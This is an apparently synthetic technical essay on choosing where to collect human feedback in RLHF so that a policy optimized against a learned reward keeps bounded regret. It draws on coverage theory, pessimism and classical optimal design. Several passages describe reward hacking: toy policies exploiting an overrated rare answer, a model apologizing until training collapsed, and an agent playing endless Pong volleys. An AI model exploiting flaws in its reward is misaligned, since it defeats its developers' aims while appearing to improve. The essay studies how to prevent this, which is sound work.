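# Choosing where to collect human feedback so that optimized policies have bounded regret

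## What goes wrong when a reward is learned from the wrong examples?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. People judge a sample of the system's outputs. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and can then score any number of new outputs without human help. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the system until its outputs get high scores. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chatbots.

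Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a good effort to collect human feedback costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. So people label a tiny share of what the system could produce, and the reward model has to predict how they would judge the rest. A poor choice of which outputs to label can leave a reward model that is right about nearly everything people checked and badly wrong about the outputs the optimized system ends up producing. Experimental design, a branch of statistics much older than machine learning, studies how to choose which measurements to take when they are expensive.

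### From labels to a policy

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each clip one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network learned to predict their picks, and the agent trained on the network's scores while the contractors compared new clips of its latest behaviour. Feedback from people on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment was enough to train it. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of someone's time.

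Developers of language models do much the same with text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. A developer first trains the model to imitate good human-written answers, then has people compare pairs of the model's answers, fits a reward model to the comparisons, and finally optimizes the language model against that reward model.

A *state* is the situation the system faces, and an *action* is what it does there. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. For a language model, the state is the prompt x, the action is the whole answer y, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. In the usual set-up, the answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so each interaction lasts one step.

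Let r(x, y) be the true reward, meaning the score that people's considered judgement would give to answer y. The value J(π) of a policy is the true reward it earns on average. Its *regret* is the value it gives up compared with the best available policy π*:

Reg(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

The *labelling distribution*, written ρ, describes how the labels are spread over prompts and answers. The people who collect the data choose ρ, but they often do so by default when they sample answers from the current model and send those out for labelling. In that case, ρ matches what the model tends to produce.

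Many tasks take more than one step, and then actions change which states come next. Lambert's thermostat is a handy case. It aims for 70°F, earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of that, and can only switch a heater on or off. A policy that heats only when the room is below 70°F spends most of its time near the target. A policy that never switches the heater off spends its time in an overheated room. The *visit distribution* μ_π records this. It gives the share of time that policy π spends on each pair of state s and action a. The definition in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts later steps by a factor γ below 1:

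μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. For tasks that never end, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses the plain long-run frequency instead. A policy's value is then, up to a constant factor, the average of r under μ_π. Regret in a long task therefore has the same form as regret on a single prompt, where μ_π is the chance of the prompt times the chance of the answer. This form also makes it easy to see the danger of learning a reward from the wrong examples. For instance, labels taken from a sensible thermostat include no overheated rooms, so a reward model can't learn from them how to score an overheated room.

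### What a comparison reveals

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

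If two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better answer, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

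Comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards, because adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. A single comparison is also weak evidence. When the true difference is 1, more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. The majority of 25 independent comparisons is wrong less than 1% of the time, but this requires 25 labels for each pair of answers. Real people are noisier still. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their contractors answered at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

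### A small error in a bad place

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. A is excellent, B is nearly as good, and C and D are worthless. The current model rarely produces C or D, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except C.

| Answer | True reward | Probability under the current model | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
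| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The usual way to check a reward model is to hold back some of the labels, fit on the remainder and measure the error on those held back. Where labels are scores, this estimates the average error under ρ:

error(ρ) = Σ ρ(x, y) · |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)|

where r̂ is the learned reward. With ρ equal to the current model, the only contribution comes from C, and it is 0.01 × 1.01, or about 0.01. On a scale where good answers earn 1, that looks excellent. Accuracy on comparisons looks excellent too. If one draws pairs of different answers from the current model, the learned scores put about 96% of them in the right order.

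Optimizing the model against the learned reward makes it answer C every time, because C has a learned reward of 1.01 and no other answer has more than 1. The model's average true reward falls from 0.942 to 0, and its regret is 1, the maximum in this example. Its average learned reward rises from 0.952 to 1.01, so a developer who tracked only the learned reward would think the model had improved.

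The error did damage because it fell on C, even though its average size was tiny. Had the reward model overrated B by 0.2 instead, the average error would have been 0.076, more than seven times larger, but the optimized policy would have answered B, for a regret of only 0.1. Had it underrated D by 1.01, the average error would have been exactly the same as with the error on C, but the regret would have been zero. So a lower average error under the current model does not imply lower regret. If ρ were spread evenly over the four answers, the error on C would raise the average to about 0.25, which would be hard to overlook.

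Developers normally limit optimization by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, write the result of such training as the starting probability of each answer multiplied by exp(β · r̂) and then rescaled, where a larger β means harder optimization. In the table, the learned reward of C is only 0.01 higher than that of A, so β would have to exceed 400 before C became the more likely of the two. The penalty works against an overestimate this small, but a larger overestimate of a rare answer can overcome it with much less optimization. If the learned reward of C were 3, the average error would still be only 0.03, but C would overtake A once β passed about 2, and at β = 4 the optimized model would answer C 97% of the time.

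### Why ordinary sampling misses it

The learned reward could stay wrong about C because no one had labeled C. If people label 100 answers from the current model, there is a 37% chance that none of them is C. It takes 299 labels to be 95% sure of seeing C at least once.

The waste is worse with comparisons. Among pairs of different answers drawn from the current model, 92% compare A with B. Learning which of the two is better matters little, because confusing them causes a regret of at most 0.1. Each label also provides little evidence about which is better, because the better answer has only a 52.5% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model.

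The four-answer toy example makes the problem look easier than it is because it has only one overrated bad answer. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a version with one good output and K bad ones. The starting model produces a bad output with a small probability ε, split evenly among the K, and the scores overrate all of them. With ε = 0.01 and K = 1,000, ten thousand labels on the starting model's outputs would include a bad one about a hundred times. If each label corrects only the score of its own output, about 900 bad outputs keep their inflated scores, and strong enough optimization will steer the policy toward them. Real reward models generalize from one output to similar ones, which helps when the similarity is relevant but can also spread a mistake across a whole kind of answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model gave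 high scores to apologies and the policy apologized until training collapsed.

In one variant of their first experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, before the agent had learned anything. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so it played endless volleys. They thought the reward model had captured only part of the task because the distribution of states the agent visited had shifted during training, while the labels all came from the start.

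Held-out tests cannot catch this if the held-out labels come from the same ρ as the training labels. Liu and colleagues point out that the error that matters is the error at the output optimization selects, and that good prediction under the old distribution does not guarantee good prediction under the new one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy only with respect to a distribution of output pairs, and cautions that a benchmark made of other models' outputs may mislead. The paper also proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training very slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. This slowdown is unrelated to rare answers and is a much milder failure than answer C.

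In the four-answer example, more labels of the same kind would eventually solve the problem. C has a probability of 1%, so it will turn up in enough samples, and the reward model can give each answer its own score. For a real reward model, more labels may not be enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. The best fit is then a compromise, and ρ determines which answers it fits well. Even with unlimited labels on the starting model's answers, training finds the parameters that fit those answers best, and other parameters would generally fit the trained policy's answers better.

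### Choosing ρ

The design problem is then the following. There is money for n labels. Before seeing any of them, choose ρ so that whatever the true reward turns out to be, the policy that looks best on the learned reward has small regret:

choose ρ to minimize the largest possible Reg(π̂), where π̂ is the policy optimized against the reward fitted to n labels from ρ

"Largest possible" matters because the designer does not know that C is the trap. It could just as well be D, so ρ has to guard against both. With noise-free scores, the easy solution in this example is to label each answer once. Those four labels guarantee that every answer is covered, which 299 labels on answers sampled from the current model do not quite guarantee. Comparisons take more labels because each pair needs repeats, but the same approach still means moving labels from A against B to pairs that include C or D.

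Spreading the labels evenly does not work for language models, because almost every possible string of words is gibberish and people would spend nearly the whole budget rejecting it. The labels have to cover what an optimized policy might plausibly do. This is circular, because the policy depends on the reward model, which depends on the labels, which depend on ρ.

One remedy is to keep collecting feedback as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues did this by sending clips of the agent's latest behaviour to the contractors throughout training, and Lambert reports that people who collect preference data for language models generally hold that the best data comes from recent versions of the model in training. Dandapanthula and colleagues object that each round needs a new batch of labels and another training run. The alternative is to choose the examples more carefully before collecting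 any labels. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) takes this approach by selecting a fixed number of answer pairs, having people compare them, fitting the reward, and only then fine-tuning the model. The pairs must be chosen well, because no later round of labels will correct a poor selection.

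## Which policies must the labels cover?

Optimizing the learned reward selects a bad policy only if errors in that reward make up for the policy's loss in true reward, so selecting a worse policy requires more error. The labelling distribution ρ determines how much of that error shows up in the labels, and a short calculation turns this into a condition on ρ.

### How much error a bad policy needs

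Write e(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) for the error of the learned reward at state s and action a. A policy's value is its average reward under its visit distribution (counted per step if the task is long). So the learned reward gives policy π a score of J(π) + Σ μ_π · e, where the sum runs over all state-action pairs, and it gives the best policy π* a score of J(π*) + Σ μ_π* · e. Policy π catches up with π* only if

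Σ (μ_π − μ_π*) · e ≥ Reg(π)

The errors must favour π over π* by at least the regret of π. Errors cancel out in places that both policies visit equally often. A constant error also cancels out, since each visit distribution sums to one.

Now suppose the average absolute error under ρ is at most ε. Multiplying and dividing each term by ρ gives

Σ (μ_π − μ_π*) · e ≤ Σ (|μ_π − μ_π*| / ρ) · ρ|e| ≤ ε · max |μ_π − μ_π*| / ρ

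where the maximum is over state-action pairs. If the right-hand side is below Reg(π), errors of this size cannot lift π to the level of π*. The first condition for ruling out π is therefore

ε · max |μ_π − μ_π*| / ρ < Reg(π)

For these two policies the bound is exact, because the whole error could sit at the one pair with the largest ratio.

Statisticians more often work with squared errors, which count one large error more heavily than many small ones. Suppose the root-mean-square error under ρ is at most ε, so that Σ ρe² ≤ ε². Split each term of the sum into (μ_π − μ_π*)/√ρ times √ρ · e. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the two sums of squares, then gives the second condition:

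ε² · Σ (μ_π − μ_π*)² / ρ < Reg(π)²

Both conditions divide by ρ, so the left-hand side is infinite if either π or π* visits a place that the other does not and that nobody labels. Greater accuracy elsewhere does not help. A designer who tolerates some regret needs the condition to hold for every policy whose regret exceeds the tolerated amount.

Comparing π with π* alone is enough to rule π out, because a policy that scores below π* cannot have the highest score. The comparison isn't always necessary, because π must also outscore every other policy to be chosen, and if an error lowers the score of π*, a third policy nearly as good as π* may have the highest score instead.

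### Solving the four-answer example

The true rewards were 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C and D. If the developer accepts a regret of 0.1, B is good enough, and ρ only has to rule out policies that answer C or D. Checking policies that always give the same answer is enough, because a policy that mixes answers gets the top score only if each answer in the mix does.

The policy that always answers C has a regret of 1 and differs from π* by 1 at both A and C. So the first condition requires ε to be below both ρ(A) and ρ(C), and the second requires ε² · (1/ρ(A) + 1/ρ(C)) to be below 1. The same holds for the policy that always answers D, with D replacing C.

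| Labelling distribution | Shares of A, B, C, D | Tolerated average absolute error | Tolerated root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.354 |
| Best for absolute error | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.408 |
| Best for root-mean-square error | 0.414, 0, 0.293, 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 |

For absolute error, the best design maximizes the smallest of ρ(A), ρ(C) and ρ(D), so each is one third. For root-mean-square error, the best design makes ρ(A) √2 times as large as each of the other two, because A appears in both comparisons.

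The error on C that ruined the optimized policy averages 0.0101 under the current model, barely above the tolerance for this distribution. It would average 0.337 under the best design for absolute error.

The best designs spend nothing on B, even though the current model produces it 38% of the time, because no error on B can do harm here. If the learned reward for B is too high, the policy answers B and loses 0.1, which the developer has agreed to accept. If it is too low, A still beats C and D. Labeling B would only leave less money for labeling the answers where errors can do harm.

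This depends on the tolerance. If the developer accepted a regret of only 0.05, B would count as a bad answer, and it would be hard to rule out because an error of 0.1 is enough to make it win. The best design for absolute error would then put 0.455 of the labels on each of A and B and 0.045 on each of C and D, and it would tolerate an average error of only 0.045. C and D need a tenth of B's labels because their regret is ten times as large, so they could win only through a larger error, which fewer labels are enough to detect.

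The same example shows how comparing with π* alone can be too strict. Suppose the labels have shares 0.01, 0.59, 0.20 and 0.20, and the tolerated regret is again 0.1. The first condition allows an average error of only 0.01, because an error of 1 on A would lower A's score to C's. But B would then have the highest score, and choosing B is within the tolerated regret. For C to win, its score must reach B's as well. The smallest average error that achieves this is 0.181, which comes from raising C to 0.9 and lowering A to 0.9. The true tolerance is therefore about eighteen times what the condition allows.

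### When there are many bad answers

The accuracy required with four answers is manageable, but it rises with the number of bad answers. Take one answer worth 1 and K answers worth nothing. Their shares under ρ add up to one, so at least one answer has a share of 1/(K+1) or less. An error of size 1 on that answer can make the good answer tie with a worthless one, and optimization may then pick the worthless one. So no ρ can guarantee a good choice if the average absolute error is allowed to reach 1/(K+1). With K = 1,000, the learned reward's average error has to be below 0.001.

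The tolerable error is larger when measured as root-mean-square, because squaring gives a single large mistake more weight. The best design gives the good answer √K times the share of labels that each bad answer gets, and it tolerates an error of up to 1/(1+√K), or about 0.03 for K = 1,000.

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result that includes this limit. The *concentrability* of ρ is the largest ratio μ_π/ρ over all policies and state-action pairs, and the *coverability* of the task is the lowest concentrability that any ρ can achieve. The paper shows that coverability equals the sum, over state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy visits each pair. With one prompt, every answer is given with certainty by some policy, so the sum is the number of answers, K + 1. In tasks with many steps,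 the sum can be far smaller than the number of state-action pairs, because different policies may reach much the same states even when they act differently.

One way to avoid the limit is to restrict the policies. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, observe that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model already does this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the trained policy's probability for any answer is between exp(−β) and exp(β) times the starting model's, where β is again the strength of optimization. Labels from the starting model therefore cover every policy that training could produce, with a ratio of at most exp(β). This bound is 55 for β = 4 and 22,000 for β = 10, so labels from the starting model are enough when optimization is weak, but the guarantee weakens quickly as β grows.

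Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a sharper bound for the same kind of training. When the objective includes the penalty, regret is at most the product of β/2, the variance of the error under ρ, and a coverage ratio. The ratio involves only the policies that training would produce from mixtures of the true and learned rewards. They start from this bound to construct their proposed labelling distribution, the envelope distribution.

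The other way to escape is to let the reward model generalize. The K-answer limit assumes that an error on one answer implies nothing about any other. Suppose instead that a *feature vector* φ of d numbers describes each answer, and that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, θᵀφ. Then every error has the form φᵀδ, where δ is the error in the weights, and the mean squared error under ρ is δᵀV(ρ)δ. Here V(ρ) is the *design matrix*, the average of φφᵀ under ρ. The derivation goes through as before and gives

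ε² · (φ_π − φ_π*)ᵀ V(ρ)⁻¹ (φ_π − φ_π*) < Reg(π)²

where φ_π is the average feature vector of policy π. The condition now asks whether the labels cover the *direction* in which π differs from π*. If each answer has a feature of its own, this is the old condition. If all thousand worthless answers share one feature vector, a label on any of them counts for all, and a design that splits the labels evenly between the good answer and the bad ones tolerates an error of 0.5. The gain is real only if answers that share features deserve similar scores.

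### Designing without knowing which policies are bad

The conditions depend on π* and Reg(π), which the designer doesn't know. A designer who already knew which answers were worthless wouldn't need labels. In the four-answer example, the best design leaves out B because B is good enough, but determining that requires knowing the true reward.

Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, ran into the same circle in a closely related problem. They want to find the best item from a list, using as few noisy scores as possible, when the reward is linear in known features. The ideal allocation minimizes the largest value, over all inferior items z, of

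(φ_z* − φ_z)ᵀ V(ρ)⁻¹ (φ_z* − φ_z) / gap(z)²

where z* is the best item and gap(z) is what one loses by choosing z. This is the root-mean-square condition with Reg² moved to the other side. They prove that the number of scores any reliable method needs is at least proportional to this quantity, and that labelling in the ideal proportions comes within a logarithmic factor of it. Applied to the four answers, it comes to about 400 for someone who insists on finding A, against 5.8 for someone who is happy with B. Insisting on the very best answer is some seventy times more expensive here than avoiding the worthless ones.

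Fiez and colleagues note that the ideal allocation can't be used in practice because it depends on the unknown weights. An allocation fixed in advance has to cover the difference between every pair of candidates, because any of them might be the best and any other might be its rival. In some cases, any such allocation needs about d times as many labels as the ideal one. Their own algorithm nearly matches the ideal allocation by working in rounds. Each round spreads its labels over the differences between the remaining candidates, drops those that are clearly worse, and halves the size of the gap it looks for. However, someone has to collect and process the labels between rounds.

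The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about tasks with many steps, where nobody can compute the usual coverage coefficient exactly from data because it depends on the unknown π*. One response is reward-free exploration, in which an agent gathers data good enough for every possible reward but needs more samples to do so.

Practical designs replace the true reward, which is unknown, with a class of rewards that might be true, and cover every policy that would be bad under some member of the class. If the class contains all rewards between 0 and 1 on four answers, any answer could be the best and any could be worthless, so labelling all four equally often is the natural choice. This tolerates an average absolute error of 0.25, against 0.333 for the informed design, which uses the true reward. The gap is small here but can be much larger. Suppose a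 prompt has 1,000 answers, of which one is best, 989 are nearly as good and 10 are worthless. Labelling them all equally often tolerates an error of 0.001, while a designer who knew which ten were worthless could label only those and the best answer, and tolerate 1/11, or about 0.09.

The choice of class is therefore the main decision. A class of linear rewards with few features leaves few directions to cover. The classical G-optimal design covers them by minimizing the largest prediction variance over all candidates, which doesn't require knowing the weights. If the class lets every answer have its own reward, the K-answer limit applies again. Checking policies one at a time is infeasible either way, since ten actions in each of twenty states already allow 10²⁰ policies.

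### What changes if the optimizer is cautious

All of this assumes that training maximizes the learned reward without allowing for its errors. A more cautious optimizer doesn't need the labels to cover as much. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) explains why with a bound on the regret from optimizing any stand-in for the true objective. Regret is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if there is at least one good policy that the stand-in does not underrate by much. The second is the largest amount by which the stand-in overrates any policy. The first term is usually easy to make small, for instance by adding expert demonstrations to the data. The second is harder, because a single badly overrated policy is enough to make it large.

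*Pessimism* removes the second term. Suppose the labels support an estimate Ĵ(π) of each policy's value together with an uncertainty u(π), such that the truth is within u(π) of the estimate for every policy. The cautious optimizer picks the policy π̂ with the highest lower confidence bound, L(π) = Ĵ(π) − u(π). Then

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2u(π*)

The first step holds because L never exceeds a policy's true value, the second because π̂ has the highest L, and the third because the estimate of π*'s value is off by at most u(π*). So regret is at most 2u(π*), which doesn't depend on the uncertainty about any other policy. A similar bound holds if π* is replaced with any policy that is nearly as good, as long as that policy's regret is added.

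In the four-answer example, suppose 100 people each score one answer from the current model, and 60 of them see A, 38 see B, one sees C and one sees D. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a reasonable uncertainty for an answer with n labels is 2/√n. Subtracting this from the learned rewards of 1, 0.9, 1.01 and 0 gives lower bounds of about 0.74 for A, 0.58 for B, −0.99 for C and −2 for D. The cautious optimizer therefore answers A, even though C is still overrated, because C's single label leaves its reward too uncertain.

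Pessimism changes which ρ is a good choice. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes two coefficients: the largest ratio μ_π/ρ for the best policy alone, and the largest over all policies. For labels drawn from the current model, the first is 1/0.60, or about 1.7, and the second is 1/0.01, or 100. Plain optimization depends on the second coefficient because it uses every reward estimate as is. Pessimism depends only on the first because it penalizes estimates based on few labels, so labels from the current model are a good choice for pessimism but a bad one for plain optimization.

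### The result for human comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this works when the labels are comparisons. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is linear, θᵀφ, with known, fixed, bounded features φ and bounded weights θ. In a language model, the features would typically come from the network with its last layer removed, so learning the reward means fitting only a new last layer.

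Their algorithm first fits the weights in the ordinary way, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. It then draws an ellipsoid around the fitted weights that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the comparisons covered well and wide in the others. Finally, the algorithm scores each policy by the worst weights in the ellipsoid and picks the policy with the best worst case. If the comparisons leave no relevant direction entirely uncovered, the regret is at most

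C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ_π* − v)‖

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The matrix Σ is the counterpart of V(ρ) for comparisons, built from differences between the feature vectors of the two answers. The last factor measures coverage, and π* is the only policy in it. The vector v is a freely chosen reference point, included because comparisons reveal only differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. A matching lower bound shows that, up to a constant, no method does better in the worst case among problems with the same coverage.

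The bound's usefulness depends partly on the factor γ, which shrinks exponentially as the largest possible difference between two rewards grows. When one answer is far better, people nearly always choose it, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much better it is. If rewards can differ by as much as 5, 1/γ is about 150, compared with 4 when all rewards are nearly equal.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that ordinary fitting followed by plain optimization can fail however many comparisons one collects. Their example has four actions with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1:

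| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons pit action 1 against action 2. The last one pits action 2 against action 3, and it is the only evidence about the first weight. Action 3 is better by 1, but with probability 0.27 the person picks action 2 anyway. The fitted first weight then comes out positive, which makes actions 1 and 2 look better than 3 and 4, and the policy loses at least 1. More comparisons between actions 1 and 2 do nothing to correct this, so the expected regret stays above 0.1. (The theorem claims this for every n above 1, though one step of the proof uses n > 500.)

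The pessimistic version succeeds on the same data, with regret that shrinks like 1/√n, even though no comparison includes action 4, the best one. Action 4's features are the difference between those of actions 1 and 2, so the n − 1 comparisons between these two terrible actions show how much better action 4 is than action 3. Labels cover a policy if they cover its direction in feature space, which is sometimes possible without labelling anything the policy does. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the plain optimizer kept choosing badly, while the pessimistic one's regret fell towards zero.

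*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to rewards that can be nonlinear and can depend on a whole sequence of steps. It also proves lower bounds showing that some coverage of the target policy is necessary. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes recent theory as generally moving from requiring coverage of all policies to requiring coverage of one.

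### Where caution falls short

Pessimism cannot find a good policy if the labels give no information about it. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example with three actions. Every label falls on the first action, which earns 0. One of the other two earns 1, but the data are the same whichever one it is. Any method gives at least one of those two a probability of one half or less, and if that action is the good one, the method's regret is at least one half.

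Pessimism, which picks the option with the highest lower bound, is also not the best rule in every situation. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares it with picking the highest estimate and picking the highest upper bound, given a list of options and a fixed number of scores for each. In the worst case over all rewards, the three rules are equally good up to logarithmic factors, and the number of labels on the least-labelled option limits them all. This doesn't contradict the guarantees for pessimism, because the worst case includes the possibility that the least-labelled option is the best one. On particular problems, the rules differ a lot. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has many labels. The highest-estimate rule also needs many labels on every worse option. If all the labels are on bad options, pessimism picks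 one of those, and the upper-bound rule does better by picking an unlabelled option.

Xiao and colleagues still see reason to favour pessimism because the last situation is rare. If five of ten options, chosen at random, have many labels and the other five have one each, their regret bound is better for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 99.6%. I think the case for pessimism would be even stronger for language models if uncertainty were easier to measure.

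Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most policies have little data behind them. These are the conditions in which trusting every estimate fails.

The difficulty is that the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues requires fixed features, while developers usually train the whole network. For nonlinear rewards, their error bound contains a term that does not vanish however many labels one adds. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that an ordinary reward model outputs a single score, with no principled measure of how sure it is. They propose learning a distribution of possible rewards for each answer and optimizing

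−(1/β) · log E[exp(−β · r)]

where the average runs over that distribution. For small β this is close to the mean, and for large β it approaches the worst case, so harder optimization brings more caution. If two equally credible reward models score answer C at 0 and 2.02, their mean is 1.01, but at β = 4 the formula gives 0.17. Answer A, which both score at 1, keeps its 1.

Other methods use cruder signals. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic and aims to optimize against it without any further penalty. All of these methods protect only as well as they measure uncertainty. An overrated answer goes undetected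 if it looks typical or if every reward model overrates it in the same way.

The penalty that developers already use for moving away from the starting model is the simplest kind of pessimism, because it treats everything unlike the starting model as equally doubtful. Buckman and colleagues show that the policy may never become optimal, even with unlimited data, because the penalty remains where data are plentiful. In their experiments on small video games, the plain optimizer did well when the data came from highly varied behaviour and badly when they came from a near-optimal player. Pessimism can therefore do more harm than good when the labels are broad enough. On Freeway, for example, the plain optimizer came close to the optimum with moderately varied data, while the pessimistic method barely improved on copying the player.

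## What do classical optimal designs guarantee?

A plain optimizer can do well if its data are varied enough, and experimental design nearly solves the problem of getting that variety from few labels when the reward is linear in d known features. The right labelling distribution ρ limits the error in the value of every policy at once, and the number of labels needed depends on d, not on the number of policies.

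### How accurate is a fitted reward?

Suppose for now that people give each answer a score (comparisons change the design somewhat). A label on a candidate with feature vector φ is then

y = θᵀφ + noise

where θ holds the true weights and the noise is independent from label to label, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A candidate is anything people could label, such as an answer or a state-action pair. Least squares picks the weights θ̂ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the labels and the predictions. The solution is

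θ̂ = (Σ φφᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φy = θ + (Σ φφᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φ · noise

where the sums run over the n labels. If the labels follow ρ, then Σ φφᵀ equals n times the design matrix V(ρ). So θ̂ is right on average, and the variance of the predicted reward θ̂ᵀφ is

(σ²/n) · φᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ

The last part, φᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ, is the *variance factor* of φ. It depends on ρ but not on the labels, so a designer can compute it before collecting any.

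Suppose that 98 of 100 candidates are ordinary answers with features (1, 0) and the other two are unusual answers with features (0, 1). If people label candidates picked uniformly, V(ρ) is diagonal with entries 0.98 and 0.02, so the variance factors are 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02 for ordinary answers and 1/0.02 = 50 for unusual ones. With 100 labels and σ = 1, the predicted reward has a standard error of 0.10 for ordinary answers and 0.71 for unusual ones. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an error of 0.71 makes the prediction nearly uninformative.

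Splitting the labels evenly between the two kinds of answers makes both variance factors 2 and both standard errors 0.14. The estimates become slightly less accurate for ordinary answers but much more accurate for unusual ones. Uniform sampling would need 2,500 labels to reach a standard error of 0.14 for unusual answers.

### Which error should the design minimize?

The matrix V(ρ) describes the errors in all directions, and a designer has to reduce it to one number to minimize. The classical criteria do this in different ways.

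| Criterion | What ρ does | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | maximizes the determinant of V(ρ) | all the weights jointly, by minimizing the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible weights |
| G-optimal | minimizes the largest φᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ over all candidates | the candidate with the least certain reward |
| A-optimal | minimizes the sum of the diagonal of V(ρ)⁻¹ | the average squared error of the weights |
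| c-optimal | minimizes cᵀV(ρ)⁻¹c for one chosen vector c | a single combination of the weights |

A c-optimal design suits someone who wants to estimate only one linear combination of the reward parameters, with weights c. To learn only the reward of the unusual answers, one would set c = (0, 1) and use all 100 labels on them. This gives a standard error of 0.10 but leaves the reward of ordinary answers unknown. To compare two policies fixed in advance, c would be the difference between their average feature vectors. But a designer who must guard against whatever policy optimization produces doesn't know c in advance.

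A-optimality depends on the units of the features. Suppose someone records the second feature on a different scale, so that the unusual answers have the features (0, 0.1). The answers are the same, but the second weight and its error are now ten times larger. The A-optimal design moves from an even split to putting 10/11 of the labels on the unusual answers, which raises the standard error for ordinary ones to 0.33. The D- and G-optimal designs stay at an even split. This is a good reason to prefer the D- and G-optimal designs, because the scale of a feature inside a neural network is more or less arbitrary.

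G-optimality fits the problem of bounded regret best, because optimization favors overestimated candidates and the G-optimal design limits the error in any candidate's estimated reward. The G-optimal criterion is a maximum over many candidates, which is hard to work with. Optimizing the determinant instead is much easier and gives the same designs.

### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that the following three statements about a design ρ are equivalent, as long as the candidates' feature vectors span all d dimensions:

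1. ρ is D-optimal.
2. ρ is G-optimal.
3. The largest variance factor of any candidate equals d.

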